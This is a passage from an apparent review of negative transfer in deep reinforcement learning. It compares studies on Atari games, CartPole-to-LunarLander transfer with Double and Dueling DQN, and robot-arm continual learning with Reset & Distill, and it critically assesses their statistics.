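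In River Raid, Tyo and Lipton count negative transfer in two of six cases when the copied layers were fine-tuned and in all six when they were frozen, though they also write that the agent trained from scratch beat every fine-tuned one. They recommend fine-tuning, but Sabatelli and Geurts found that freezing worked better on Catch, so neither method seems better in general.

Tyo and Lipton also cautiously suggest that features from simpler games may help in more complex ones. Sabatelli and Geurts say their results contradict this. Three games are too few to establish such a rule. The transfers between Catch versions do not support it either, since going from the basic version to the noisy one gave the lowest ratio of all.

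### Double and dueling DQN from CartPole to LunarLander

Both of these studies changed the games and kept the agents fixed. Nasir, Dossa and colleagues (2026) instead compared two agents on one change of task in *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer*. The source task was CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the target was LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft. In both games, the agent receives a short list of numbers instead of a picture. Each agent trained for 500 episodes per task, with five random seeds.

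Since CartPole has four inputs and LunarLander has eight, the networks needed new first layers as well as new last layers. Only layers in between carried over. These layers stayed frozen for the first 100 episodes on LunarLander, and then the whole network learned.

| Agent | LunarLander from scratch | LunarLander after CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 160.6 (50.6) | 182.6 (31.6) |
| Dueling DQN | 72.2 (115.3) | −156.9 (15.0) |

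The figures are average validation rewards, with standard deviations in brackets. For Double DQN, the small gain could easily be chance (p = 0.42), although the paper also calls it robust positive transfer. The five pre-trained dueling agents did much worse, all scoring below every one of the five pre-trained Double DQN agents. Only 2 of the 252 ways of dividing ten results into two equal groups separate the groups this completely (p = 0.0079).

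A test for negative transfer should compare the pre-trained dueling agents with dueling agents trained from scratch, but Nasir and colleagues compare them with Double DQN trained from scratch, which is stronger. Pre-training still probably harmed the dueling agents, because the average scores with and without it differ by about twice the larger standard deviation. The exact scores are less reliable. The paper's results section gives validation rewards of −60 and −370 for the two pre-trained agents, while its statistical section gives the different figures shown in the table. In both sections, the pre-trained dueling agent scores more than 300 points below the other pre-trained agent.

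Nasir and colleagues suggest that Double DQN's reduced bias makes its features more robust, and that separating state values from advantages makes errors worse when the features don't fit. The experiment can't confirm either idea. It is also unclear what useful knowledge could have carried over, since the old layers received their inputs from a new, randomly initialized layer. The result may reflect how each network learns from an awkward starting point more than it reflects skills from CartPole.

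### Harm without a reset layer

Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on pairs of robot-arm tasks, so a mismatched last layer can't explain the negative transfer they found. Their agents used PPO and SAC, which counts against Sabatelli and Geurts's view that poor transfer is specific to deep Q-networks.

Negative transfer varied by type of task. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks didn't cause much of it and weren't much affected by it. Pushing tasks did little harm when they came first but were often hard to learn when they came second. Sweeping tasks both caused negative transfer and were affected by it. The problem was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. Negative transfer was also frequent in a smaller set of 24 task pairs from another collection of simulated control problems, and was again more severe with PPO.

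A general loss of learning ability doesn't seem to explain why agents failed push-wall after sweep-into. The usual signs of such a loss also conflicted. Many of the network's units were inactive and its features had become less varied, which suggests that it was losing the ability to learn. But its weights were still changing a good deal and the loss function had kept its curvature, which suggests that it could still learn.

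Their own method, Reset & Distill, gives the learning agent completely new weights before every task. After each task, a second network learns to imitate the agent's behaviour on that task and on stored examples from earlier ones, which preserves the old skills. They tested it on three sequences of eight tasks. The easy sequence joined pairs that had shown no negative transfer in the two-task runs, and the hard one contained six pairs that had shown it. The table gives the average success rate on each new task minus the rate for an agent trained from scratch.

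| Sequence | SAC, fine-tuned | SAC, reset | PPO, fine-tuned | PPO, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.096 | −0.002 | −0.379 | 0.025 |
| Random | −0.193 | −0.014 | −0.425 | 0.013 |
| Hard | −0.500 | −0.041 | −0.624 | 0.025 |

The values after a reset are near zero, as expected, because an agent with new weights is learning from scratch. When SAC was fine-tuned on the hard sequence, its success rate on new tasks was on average 50 percentage points lower than without any earlier training.

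A further experiment suggests that features from earlier tasks can do harm even when a new network only receives them as extra inputs. Ahn and colleagues tried an existing method that feeds these features to the learning agent through a connecting module. SAC with new weights still struggled on push-wall when it used this module, but learned the task without it. *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, adds that methods designed to increase positive transfer did not solve the problem either.

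A complete reset also gives up any benefit from earlier training, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. On the Freeway variants, it would have removed the agent's best chance of finding a reward. Resetting only the last layer, as Sabatelli and Geurts did, discards the agent's old behaviour but keeps features that may not suit the new task.
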